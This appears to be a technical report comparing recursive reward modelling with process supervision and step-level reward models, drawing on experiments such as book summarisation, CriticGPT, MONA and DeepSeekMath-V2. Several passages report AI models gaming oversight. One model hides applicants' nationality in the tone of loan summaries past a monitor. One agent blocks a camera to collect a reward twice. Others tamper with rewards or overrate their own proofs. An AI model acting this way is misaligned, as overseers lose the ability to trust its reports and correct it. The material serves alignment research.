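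In his reply, Leike also corrected the reader's picture of the method. RRM divides only the evaluation, not the task. The agent can produce its plan or its novel in any way, and users may comment on how it did so but don't have to. Dividing a sum into smaller sums belongs to a different approach, in which a system imitates how an expert reasons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* illustrates that approach with a question about how many pineapples there are in Denmark. The system splits this into smaller questions about how many people live there, how many pineapples each of them eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, and then combines the answers.

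Further levels of assistance add more quantifiers. For example, if a third agent answers the objection with a reply z, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z), which means every objection must have an adequate reply. Leike and colleagues draw two encouraging conclusions from the analogy. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, which supports the assumption that evaluation is easier. And since mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, RRM might cover a very wide range of tasks.

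Both conclusions stretch the analogy. The belief about NP concerns checks that a computer can carry out quickly and without error, while a user may find even a single objection hard to judge. The formula also describes perfect agents, whereas a trained critic may miss the worst weakness and so let a bad plan pass. And the analogy fits critics better than the novelist's other assistants, since a plot summary isn't an objection.

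### Summarising books from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this kind on a task much like judging a novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole works of fiction, which averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. This usually took three rounds of summarising summaries.

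People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and these comparisons were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Each comparison concerned a single summary in the tree, and the reward for that summary did not affect any other. A labeller took more than 12 hours on average to read a full book and over an hour more to write a summary, over 50 times as long in total as one of these smaller tasks.

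The timings also give some support to the assumption that evaluation is easier. Once labellers had spent about two and a half minutes reading a passage, they needed about four minutes to write a summary but only a minute and a half to compare two. The comparisons were also useful for training, since a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained to imitate 20,000 written summaries.

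For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than human ones. Many read like lists of events. The full-book summaries scored well below those for any of the smaller tasks, because they contained the errors from every level below.

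The errors affected the feedback too. Labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor work at one level made the training signal worse at the next. Leike and colleagues worried about this kind of accumulation. This accumulation may be one reason training on the whole tree did no better than training on the first group of passages and the summary directly above them. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this result, and their last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

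Wu and colleagues say the experiment can count as RRM if the lower summaries were meant to help people evaluate the higher ones. On that reading, it had up to three levels of recursion, although the upper two brought no measurable benefit. But Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own summaries, so labellers checked each summary against other summaries, not against the book.

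In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw little of the surrounding chapter and summarised this as a proposal of marriage. A labeller at the next level would have seen this summary but not the book, and so would have had to mark a summary that repeated the mistake as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book and use the lower summaries as aids, which is closer to what Leike and colleagues proposed. They decided against it because their models could read only a limited amount of text at once, and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers' work.

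The experiment divided the task as well as the evaluation. The model wrote its final summary from the same lower summaries that the labellers used to judge it, so it could repeat a mistake from those summaries and the labellers would have no way to notice.

### Critics as assistants

Other experiments have tested assistants that look for faults, as in Leike's example. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise those summaries. In one example, a story ends by revealing that its quiet king is "Minecraft Steve". The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. A reader who missed the clue can confirm this by rereading a few words.

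In the main experiment, people looked for as many faults as they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques written by the model. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, with a flaw the writer had tried to hide. People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. When the model had written the summaries, people found faults in 78% of them with the critiques and 54% without.

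The writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid, to check whether people were simply accepting whatever the model suggested. They accepted 71% of the criticisms made with help and 73% of those made without, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the others. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they improved even faster at criticising their own work.

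Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the model reported all the flaws it could detect. They had it write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's critiques, with people judging how serious each critique was. If the first method picks better summaries, the model's estimate reflects something that its critiques leave out.

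That is what happened with summaries, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. It also appeared in a logic puzzle, but on addition and reading-comprehension problems the critiques did better. The model may have recognised the style of a labeller whose summaries tended to be poor, as Saunders and colleagues point out, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that it was withholding specific faults. For RRM, the gap is a problem either way, because a user who gets a warning without a reason can't check it and has to trust the model.

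This experiment had one level of assistance and did not complete a step of RRM. The critic learned by imitating people's critiques rather than by reward modelling, and Saunders and colleagues left training a summariser on the assisted judgements for later work. The task was also fairly easy, since people could do it unaided in about ten minutes.

A later critic model came closer to the assistant that Leike and colleagues had described. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, based on GPT-4, to find errors in code. They trained it by reward modelling, using contractors' ratings of its critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

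CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there. When reviewers started from its critique and could delete or add comments, they wrote more comprehensive critiques than they did alone, with fewer false bugs than the model's own critiques. This is some evidence that a person and an assistant can do better together, and RRM needs that to be true at every level. But the experiment had only one level of assistance, and McAleese and colleagues did not use the assisted reviews to train a new model to write code.

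Training the critic also required known errors. Most of the training examples contained a bug that a contractor had inserted and described, so the raters knew what a good critique should mention. On unmodified code, raters agreed less about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were worse. People might not have been able to judge the critic well enough to train it without known bugs to check its critiques against.

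*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examines how to divide fact-checking between people and a model. In its experiments, people checked 611 examples on which the model was unsure, with a confidence of at most 0.75. One group worked unaided, and nine others were helped in various ways by the model's output, which is again one level of assistance.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding levels of critique helps. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice exam questions. Other participants then compared two of the answers and wrote a critique, others compared two critiques, and so on. At each level, participants also gave their own answer to the question. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 94% at the third level of critique. But much of the gain came from combining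 more people's work. A majority vote among seven original answers, which takes about as much effort, reached 86%.

Wen and colleagues then gave the same participants harder questions and had AI models write the answers and critiques. The table shows how often the participants chose the right answer, with the accuracy of the model's original answers for comparison.

| Test and model | Model's answers | People alone | People judging two model answers | With model critiques | With critiques of critiques |
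|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

People did better with the model's critiques than with its answers alone, but adding critiques of critiques lowered their accuracy in all three cases. These results don't support the idea that each new level of assistance makes judging easier when the critics are models, though the drops are too small to show that a second level does harm. They amount to one to three questions if each test had 64, as in the first experiment.

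The last column has two levels of AI assistance, but these experiments only measured people's judgements and did not train another agent on them. Wen and colleagues also had models judge at every level and found them markedly limited at higher-order critique. RRM would need assistants that are good at this to help users train critics whose objections they can't assess unaided.

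## The argument that step evaluation is recursive reward modelling, and where it fails

One could argue that a PRM scoring a solution line by line is already a case of recursive reward modelling, because process supervision and RRM both start from work that is too hard to judge as a whole and both use trained models to judge it. The version of this argument below is a reconstruction. Each premise has some support in published work, but none of the works that supply the premises combines them in this way. Other writers may have done so.

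### Where the pieces come from

Jan Leike, first author of the RRM proposal, also co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* with Hunter Lightman and colleagues. When Lightman presented that work at a forum run by OpenAI in July 2023, he described process supervision as a way to improve mathematical reasoning that might also help with alignment. RRM does not appear in the published transcript, but the transcript has gaps.

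When a listener asked how the method would extend to proofs, Lightman replied that it suits them because it doesn't need a final answer that a program can check. The difficulty is finding people who can label the steps. His team had recruited doctoral students in mathematics and physics, and olympiad problems would require still more expertise. He hoped to get more out of each label and to find more experts. In RRM, developers would train models to help the available experts judge proofs they couldn't judge alone. Lightman did raise the possibility of GPT-4 evaluating steps, but it would replace human labellers rather than helping them, and he called the results so far inconclusive.

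Leike's talks describe an idea behind both methods, that evaluation should be easier than generation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he calls this the common theme of scalable oversight, the field that includes RRM, and he explains the field as training AI systems to help people supervise. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play as well, and it is easier to choose a smartphone than to build one. He allows that there are exceptions.

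### The argument in four premises

1. Some solutions are too long or complex for a person to judge as a whole.
2. A solution is sound if all its steps are valid.
3. Each step is simpler to judge than the whole solution.
4. RRM means reducing a hard evaluation to simpler ones that trained models handle.

A PRM is a trained model that handles the steps, so it follows that judging a solution with a PRM is RRM.

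Few people would dispute the first premise. The second holds for deductive reasoning if the steps cover everything that matters. The third has weaker support, since even experts needed reference solutions to find mistakes in competition mathematics. But someone could accept all three and still reject the conclusion, because it depends mainly on the fourth.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* provides the best textual support for the argument. It says that even a yes-or-no answer becomes easier to evaluate than to produce once the user also wants an explanation, and a reasoning trace looks like such an explanation. But the remark is about a user who reads the explanation without help. It defends an assumption behind all reward modelling, recursive or not, so it supports the third premise but not the fourth.

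Another passage comes closer to describing step evaluation. Leike and colleagues say an earlier agent might help by solving sub-problems that the user has separated out. "Is line 7 valid?" could be one of these sub-problems, and a PRM could answer it. But in their account a user chooses the question and uses the answer to reach a verdict, and neither happens when a PRM scores a trace automatically.

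Leike and colleagues also recommend giving feedback at more than one level. For the novelist agent, low-level feedback would cover spelling, fluency and tone, and high-level feedback would cover plot and character. This is similar to scoring steps as well as the whole. But they present it as a way to reduce the feedback that reward modelling needs, and discuss it separately from recursion.

These passages do suggest that process supervision with a PRM is a form of *reward modelling*. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes points out that each step an AI system prints is the outcome of hidden computation, so the term "process-based" seemed to him "almost a shell game". If every step is a small outcome, a model that learns people's judgements of steps is a reward model for small outcomes. This leaves open whether any part of process supervision is recursive.

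### Matching the parts

The table matches the parts of process supervision, in its original form with human labels, to the parts of RRM. The matching is this report's own analysis and doesn't come from the literature on either method.

| Part | Process supervision | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | The policy | Agent Aₖ |
| Object of judgement | Each step of the trace | The outcome of Aₖ's work |
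| Source of the judgements | People, often with an answer or reference solution | The user, with help from Aₖ₋₁ |
| Model that learns the judgements | The PRM | The reward model for Aₖ |
| Who divides the evaluation | The policy, by writing steps | The user, perhaps with an agent's advice |
| How the parts combine | A fixed rule, such as the product | The user's own verdict |
| Who assigns credit | The person labelling the steps | Aₖ's learning algorithm |

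The PRM corresponds to the reward model for Aₖ, not to the evaluation assistant Aₖ₋₁, as the argument assumes. The PRM does the scoring in place of a person, whereas the assistant only informs the person, who then decides.

A defender could correctly reply that RRM also replaces the human judge with a reward model for most of training, because the user can't score everything Aₖ does. Replacing a person therefore can't be the difference by itself. The reward models differ in how they got their data. In RRM, the reward model learned from judgements that the user made with an earlier agent's help. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues learned from judgements that people made with only the correct final answer to guide them. In RRM's terms, this is how developers train A₁, the first agent in the chain, whose outcomes the user evaluates alone. Process supervision with human labels thus corresponds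 to the base case of the recursion.

A PRM can judge solutions that the people who trained it couldn't, if it generalises well enough. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tests this by using reward models trained on easier problems to evaluate solutions to harder ones. The reward models markedly improved results on the two hardest levels of MATH. This is the closest a plain PRM comes to RRM's progression from simple tasks to difficult ones. But RRM collects new human judgements at each level, so the user can correct a reward model that has gone wrong. Here no one gives feedback on the harder problems, so the method depends entirely on the reward model generalising correctly from the easier ones.

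Leike and colleagues compare RRM with a company in which every manager evaluates the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and the user can step in at any level. A PRM is more like an inspector who checks every item on a production line. Even if the inspections are excellent, nobody uses them to get better at judging anything else.

### Who splits the evaluation and who assigns credit

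In process supervision, the policy's output sets the steps, including where each line ends, whereas in RRM the user decides what to hand to an assistant, and the parts needn't follow the order of the work. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent reviews whether the experiments were done correctly, and whether the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results. A judge who read the paper line by line might approve every line without asking whether someone else had published the same result, because novelty isn't a property of any one line.

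This difference is partly one of degree. In RRM, agents can help the user design the split. Developers of process supervision can also take some control away from the policy, for example by requiring each step to cite its premises, as Ling and colleagues did. But a policy that controls how its work is divided for evaluation could learn to divide it in whatever way scores best. It has less opportunity to do this in RRM if the user chooses the questions after seeing the work.

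A clearer difference is that reward modelling leaves credit assignment to the agent, which Leike and colleagues count as a benefit. They contrast this with demonstrations and with feedback on the value or advantage of single actions. Both require the user to already know roughly how to do the task well, and they seldom produce an agent much better than the user.

An annotator who marks the first mistake in a solution is assigning credit by hand. The mark carries more information than an outcome label. For a ten-step solution, an outcome label has two possible values, while the position of the first mistake has eleven, counting "no mistake". But for hard problems, only an expert can provide this information.

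There are two replies. First, reward modelling lets the user help with credit assignment. Leike and colleagues say that a user with some insight into which actions matter can build it into the reward, which is called reward shaping. Second, judging whether a step is valid takes less knowledge than judging its advantage. A reader can confirm that 2(3x − 7) equals 6x − 14 without knowing whether expanding the bracket was the best next move. Both replies are sound, so the objection about credit assignment doesn't prove that the two methods are incompatible, but it does show that step labels give up one of the reasons for using reward modelling. That reason may be strong, since Jia and colleagues proved that, given good enough coverage in the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps.

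### "For all steps" and "for all objections"

The logical analogy that Leike and colleagues use for RRM offers a more precise comparison. They represent one level of assistance by ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where x could be a plan and y an objection to it. Step evaluation seems to have the same form. If V(sᵢ) means that step i is valid, the policy has to find a solution S with m steps for which every step is valid:

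∃S ∀i ≤ m V(sᵢ)

Leike and colleagues don't apply their analogy to reasoning steps, so what follows is an extension of it, using standard results from complexity theory.

The resemblance is superficial, because i takes only m values and the trace lists every step. A judge can therefore replace "for all i" with the conjunction V(s₁) ∧ … ∧ V(sₘ) and check the steps in turn. At three minutes each, 40 steps take two hours. If the number of steps and the time per step both grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, so does the total checking time. Finding a valid solution then stays within NP, the class that Leike and colleagues compare with ordinary reward modelling.

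"For all y" is different because nobody can list every possible objection. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible 20-word strings. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to read. Problems of the form ∃x ∀y, where y can be any text up to some polynomial length, belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ. This class is one level above NP, and most computer scientists believe it contains problems that NP doesn't.

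In recursive reward modelling, a trained critic searches the objections and shows the user the most serious one, which the user couldn't have found by hand. A step judge that works through a list does something the user could have done with enough time and knowledge.

A single step can also contain a "for all" claim. Suppose the review of iron supplements includes the line "no large trial has found serious harm". To confirm it, a judge would have to check every large trial, and splitting the review into steps doesn't shorten that search. A critic could refute the line by producing one trial that did find serious harm. So even under process supervision, judging some steps requires the kind of help that RRM provides.

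### Opening a step into its own argument

Now suppose that a judge who can't assess a step may ask the policy for an argument that supports it. V(sᵢ) then means that there is an argument zᵢ that the judge can check and that establishes the step. Writing W(sᵢ, zᵢ) for a successful check gives:

∃S ∀i ≤ m ∃zᵢ W(sᵢ, zᵢ)

This formula has three quantifiers, but it still adds no level of difficulty. There are only m steps, so the policy can write all the supporting arguments in advance:

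∃S ∃z₁ … ∃zₘ (W(s₁, z₁) ∧ … ∧ W(sₘ, zₘ))

The result is just a longer solution with more lines to check, like a textbook proof whose author has filled in the details.

But the steps of a supporting argument may need arguments of their own. If every argument has ten steps, six levels produce a million steps at the bottom, which is too many for anyone to check. A critic could instead choose the step of the solution that looks weakest. The policy defends it with an argument, the critic chooses the weakest-looking step of that argument, and so on. After six choices, the judge has one small step to examine.

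This is similar to the AI debates of Irving and colleagues. The judge sees only one of the million steps, so the verdict on that step settles the whole only if the critic always leads the judge to a real flaw when there is one. With ideal players, and if the number of levels can grow in proportion to the size of the problem, such exchanges can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

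Letting a judge inspect individual reasoning steps matters when the judge relies on another agent, a critic, to choose which steps to inspect. This becomes recursive reward modelling if developers first train the critic by reward modelling on short arguments that people can judge alone, and then use the judge's critic-assisted verdicts to train the next policy. A process reward model that scores every line of a fixed trace uses neither a critic to select steps nor assisted verdicts.

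### Incentives to tamper

The two methods also give the model different incentives during training. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" for interference with the process that computes an agent's reward. An agent might corrupt the user's feedback, the observations that the reward model receives or the code that computes the reward. For example, players of *Super Mario World* can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. Proposed defences include more secure software and agents that evaluate future outcomes with their current reward model, which gives them no reason to change it.

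Uesato and colleagues argue that process supervision removes much of the incentive to tamper. In their example, an assistant nudges users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If training rewards total satisfaction over many conversations, an early nudge can be reinforced because it raises later ratings. If users rate each action separately, a nudge may still change what they want, but the change can't raise the rating of the action that caused it, so training doesn't reinforce the nudge for its later effects. The usual alternative is to penalise tampering when someone notices it, but this leaves unnoticed tampering unpenalised, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure whether a system had changed its users' preferences.

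This argument requires that training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. MONA adds this condition to step scores. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the reward and approval it gets for that action, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

One experiment tested the difference on loan applications. A language model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, which gave the model a strong incentive to convey nationality in the rewrite despite the penalty.

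Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $61,468 a year and had expenses of $61,113. The summary mentioned her low debts and stable profession. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that her low margin needed careful consideration. The monitor detected nothing in either summary. The MONA model received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for the decision didn't affect how it was trained to write the summary. It did about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its results.

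Another experiment used an agent on a small grid that had to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view so that it could push both blocks in and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. But its approval scores came from a policy that the researchers already knew behaved well, and few real overseers have access to one.

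*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces those scores with ones from a trained overseer. In the best-calibrated run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and the agent may have needed more optimisation. Still, an agent that so rarely does what was intended is a poor demonstration of safety, and the result suggests that the hard part will be finding a good enough judge of steps.

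The source of the step scores also matters. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking how the decision turned out. The model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. Math-Shepherd's labels also depend on how a completer continues from a step. By the same reasoning, a policy could earn a high score for anything that helps the completer reach the right answer, including a hidden hint. A PRM trained on such labels wouldn't offer the protection that Uesato and colleagues describe, even if training treated each step separately.

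MONA doesn't stop a policy from deceiving its judge within a single step. For example, a model that can see the tests for its program can hard-code the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and to use other oversight methods for what remains. RRM could be one of those methods. Farquhar and colleagues list a reward model of the kind Leike and colleagues describe as a possible source of approval, and developers could train that model on assisted judgements. RRM would then improve the judgement, while MONA would limit what the policy could gain from the later effects of its actions.

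### Good strategies that people don't understand

OpenAI says process supervision benefits alignment because it teaches models to write reasoning that people endorse. But people can reject a good step that they don't understand.

The standard example is the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. Leike and colleagues cite it as the kind of creative solution they want AI systems to find. Someone scoring each move as AlphaGo played it would probably have penalised this one, while a user who judged only the finished game would have rewarded it.

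Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They say that a MONA agent would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems. In their account, scalable oversight tries to expand the range of strategies that human experts can understand, whereas MONA keeps the agent within that range. RRM takes the first approach, so it differs here from process supervision in aim as well as method.

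The objection is weaker for mathematical reasoning than for actions. A reader can check whether a surprising substitution in a proof follows from the earlier lines without knowing what it is for, whereas a Go move can be judged only by its effect on the game. Under the labelling rules of Lightman and colleagues, a valid substitution of this kind would probably count as neutral, not negative. The objection is stronger in mathematics when the labels also reward visible progress or require every step to be easy to verify, and the labels of Lightman and colleagues did both.

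Byrnes thinks process-based supervision would have a very serious drawback when applied to actions. His post concerns the version in which auditors approve proposals before anyone carries them out, which he now equates with MONA. He agrees that this solves a real problem by not rewarding an AI system for harmful actions whose consequences happened to help it. But he imagines that an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be an excellent idea, but to know that, the auditor would need to understand the design so far, as well as aerospace engineering and metallurgy. Finding the proposal reasonable isn't enough, because the auditor has to pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals that wouldn't advance the project.

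The example also directly challenges the third premise. The proposal is one sentence long, but judging it could take nearly as much work as repeating the project up to that point. A step is simpler to judge than the whole only if the judge can assess it without examining most of the whole.

Steps meant to gain information raise a related difficulty. In another of Byrnes's examples, the system says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the system is really unsure, because training rewards it for proposals that look useful to the auditor, whether or not they would resolve its own confusion.

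Byrnes allows that thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce these drawbacks, though he doubts they would remove them. He also warns that his conclusions rest on a particular expectation of how future AI systems will work and may not apply to language models. This warning is relevant because a language model's written reasoning gives an auditor some of the context that his imagined auditor lacks. But AI-assisted auditing, the remedy he mentions, is also what RRM proposes, which suggests that step evaluation doesn't already include it.

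### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument supports a weak claim, which is true, that process supervision and RRM both divide a hard evaluation into easier ones. Both methods therefore fail when the parts leave out something important. The stronger claim, that one method is a case of the other, is false in both directions. If people label steps unaided and a PRM learns from the labels, that is process supervision but not RRM, because no earlier agent helped with the evaluation. RRM can also occur without process supervision, as when a user rewards a finished novel after reading reports from trained assistants and nobody judges the steps by which the agent wrote it.

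The two methods answer separate questions, one about which unit receives feedback and the other about who helps to produce it. A developer can combine the answers in four ways:

| | People judge unaided | Trained assistants help people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the result | Ordinary reward modelling | RRM in its original form |
| Feedback on each step | A PRM trained on human labels | Process supervision with RRM |

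Uesato and colleagues point towards the combination in the last cell. They name amplification and debate as ways for AI systems to give people the understanding that process-based methods need to be competitive in general. They also mention working with experts, training people and giving them better tools. These are all additions to process supervision. If judging steps were already a form of RRM, it would already include the help from AI systems.

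Moving from a PRM to the last cell takes two changes. An earlier agent has to help people judge steps that they couldn't judge reliably alone, and the assisted judgements have to be used to train the next policy. Showing annotators a PRM's scores might be enough for the first change, but only if the scores make their judgements more accurate. A score alone gives annotators nothing to check, and they may defer to it.

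## Step judges that are themselves trained and assisted

Newer step judges write out their reasons before giving a score, so people or other models can examine and grade those reasons. Developers can then treat judging as a task with its own training and feedback. The assistants in RRM have to be trained this way, whereas a plain PRM, which returns only a score, is not.

### Writing the check before the score

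An ordinary PRM returns a number for each step, whereas ThinkPRM, the judge in *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), works through the solution and marks each step correct or incorrect as it goes. In the paper's example, a 1 × 1 × 1 cube is cut from the corner of a 4 × 2 × 2 block. A four-step solution concludes that the surface area is still 40, because the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. To check this, ThinkPRM recalculates the original area as 2(8 + 8 + 4) = 40 and works out which faces the cut removes and exposes. Zheng and colleagues call this type of judge a generative PRM.

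Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, added code. For each step, their judge writes an analysis and a short program that tests the step. A computer runs the program, and the judge reads the output before giving its verdict. The step's score is the probability that the judge assigns to the word "Yes":

r̂ₜ = P(Yes | problem, steps up to t, earlier checks, vₜ, fₜ)

Here vₜ is the written check of step t and fₜ is the program's output. The judge writes a somewhat different check each time, so a developer can use more computation by sampling several checks of the same step and averaging their scores.

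Zhao and colleagues used no human step labels. They had a completer continue each solution many times, and labelled a step correct if the success rate after it was at least 0.8 times the rate before it. For example, if a wrong expansion lowers successful continuations from eight in eight to five in eight, the ratio is 0.625 and the step is labelled incorrect. Math-Shepherd's hard label would have marked it correct. A larger reasoning model then judged the same steps and wrote the checks that GenPRM would learn to imitate. Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if the model's judgements matched the completer-based labels on every step, which removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples.

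Labels of this kind may become less useful as completers improve. In a preliminary experiment, *Athena* (2025) used a reasoning model as the completer and found that it labelled more than 98% of steps as correct, because the model usually recovered from earlier mistakes. Comparing success rates before and after a step wouldn't help much if both were close to 100%.

Khalifa and colleagues relied on human labels but needed very few. They had a reasoning model check solutions from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, and kept 1,000 checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label. ThinkPRM, the judge they trained on these checks, used about 8,000 step labels and beat an ordinary PRM they trained on 712,000 by up to 8 points on *ProcessBench*. When they instead kept checks whose last verdict matched whether the final answer was right, they collected nearly twice as many but trained a much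 worse judge.

### What the extra computation buys

Zhao and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data to answer yes or no without writing out a check. The table compares *ProcessBench* scores for finding the first error.

| Judge | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no written check | 63.9 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| 7B GenPRM, one check per step | 78.7 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
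| 7B GenPRM, eight checks per step | 81.0 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| 72B PRM from the Qwen team, score only | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Having the small judge write out a check added 15 points on average, and averaging eight checks added another 5. The gains were larger on harder problems. With eight checks, the judge outscored a PRM ten times its size. Most of the benefit came from the written analysis, since a version trained without code still reached 78.8. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model not specially trained as a judge, scored 87.9.

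ThinkPRM can also recheck its work when a developer adds a phrase such as "Let's verify again". For the same amount of text, this worked about as well as or slightly worse than averaging separate checks. Reasoning models without the extra training made poor use of additional text. They sometimes tried to solve the problem themselves or kept repeating text until they ran out of space, and their accuracy fell once the checks grew very long.

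Outside mathematics, the evidence conflicts. ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, yet it was better than the ordinary PRM at selecting answers, by 8 percentage points on 86 physics questions and 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. But in Lee and colleagues' comparison across 14 subjects, the PRM that wrote out its checks did worse. Their test covered far more subjects, so it is probably the better guide to how these judges perform in general.

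Written checks also create a new way for one error to lead to another. Khalifa and colleagues found that once ThinkPRM had marked a step incorrect, it became more likely to mark later steps incorrect. Its scores tended to be close to 0 or 1, so they are a poor measure of how uncertain a verdict is.

The more serious problem for RRM is that neither team checked the judge's reasons. A judge can reject a bad step for a false reason, and both filters would keep that check because its verdict is right. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty checks may have passed their filter. False reasons matter less when a program uses only the score, but a person relies on an assistant's reasons to reach a verdict.

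There is indirect evidence that the reasons contain useful information. Zhao and colleagues gave GenPRM's analyses of rejected steps to two policies and had them revise their solutions. After three rounds, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the policies criticised their own solutions, it rose only to 46.1%.

### Checking the judge's reasons in DeepSeekMath-V2

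In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check those reasons. Their system writes proofs in ordinary language, which have no final answer for a program to compare with a key. Its three roles are a proof writer, a verifier that judges the proofs, and a meta-verifier that judges the verifier's analyses.

They trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to describe a proof's faults and then predict the expert's score. Its reward, provided it followed the required format, was

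1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because the sixth line leaves a gap. A verifier that also gives 0.5 but blames the third line, which is sound, still earns the full reward. Experts therefore graded a set of the verifier's analyses as well, assessing whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict these grades, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade m:

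(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

If m is 0 for the analysis that blames the third line, the verifier now earns nothing for it.

The verifier then served as the reward model for the proof writer. At first the writer's reward was simply the verifier's score. But when the writer had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment:

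0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

In this formula, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and m is the grade for the writer's self-analysis. The table gives examples, assuming m is 1 unless the writer overrates its proof.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Writer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
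| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, but the verifier missed a fatal flaw | 0 | 0.76 |

In most rows, a writer gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it. The exception is the last row, where the verifier misses a fatal flaw. There, a writer that reports the flaw gets 0.76, while one that claims the proof is perfect could get 1. The formula therefore rewards agreeing with the verifier, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is right.

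### Where people entered and where they left

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier write several analyses of each proof to point out possible faults for human reviewers. They later automated the labelling too:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
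3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the proof's label.
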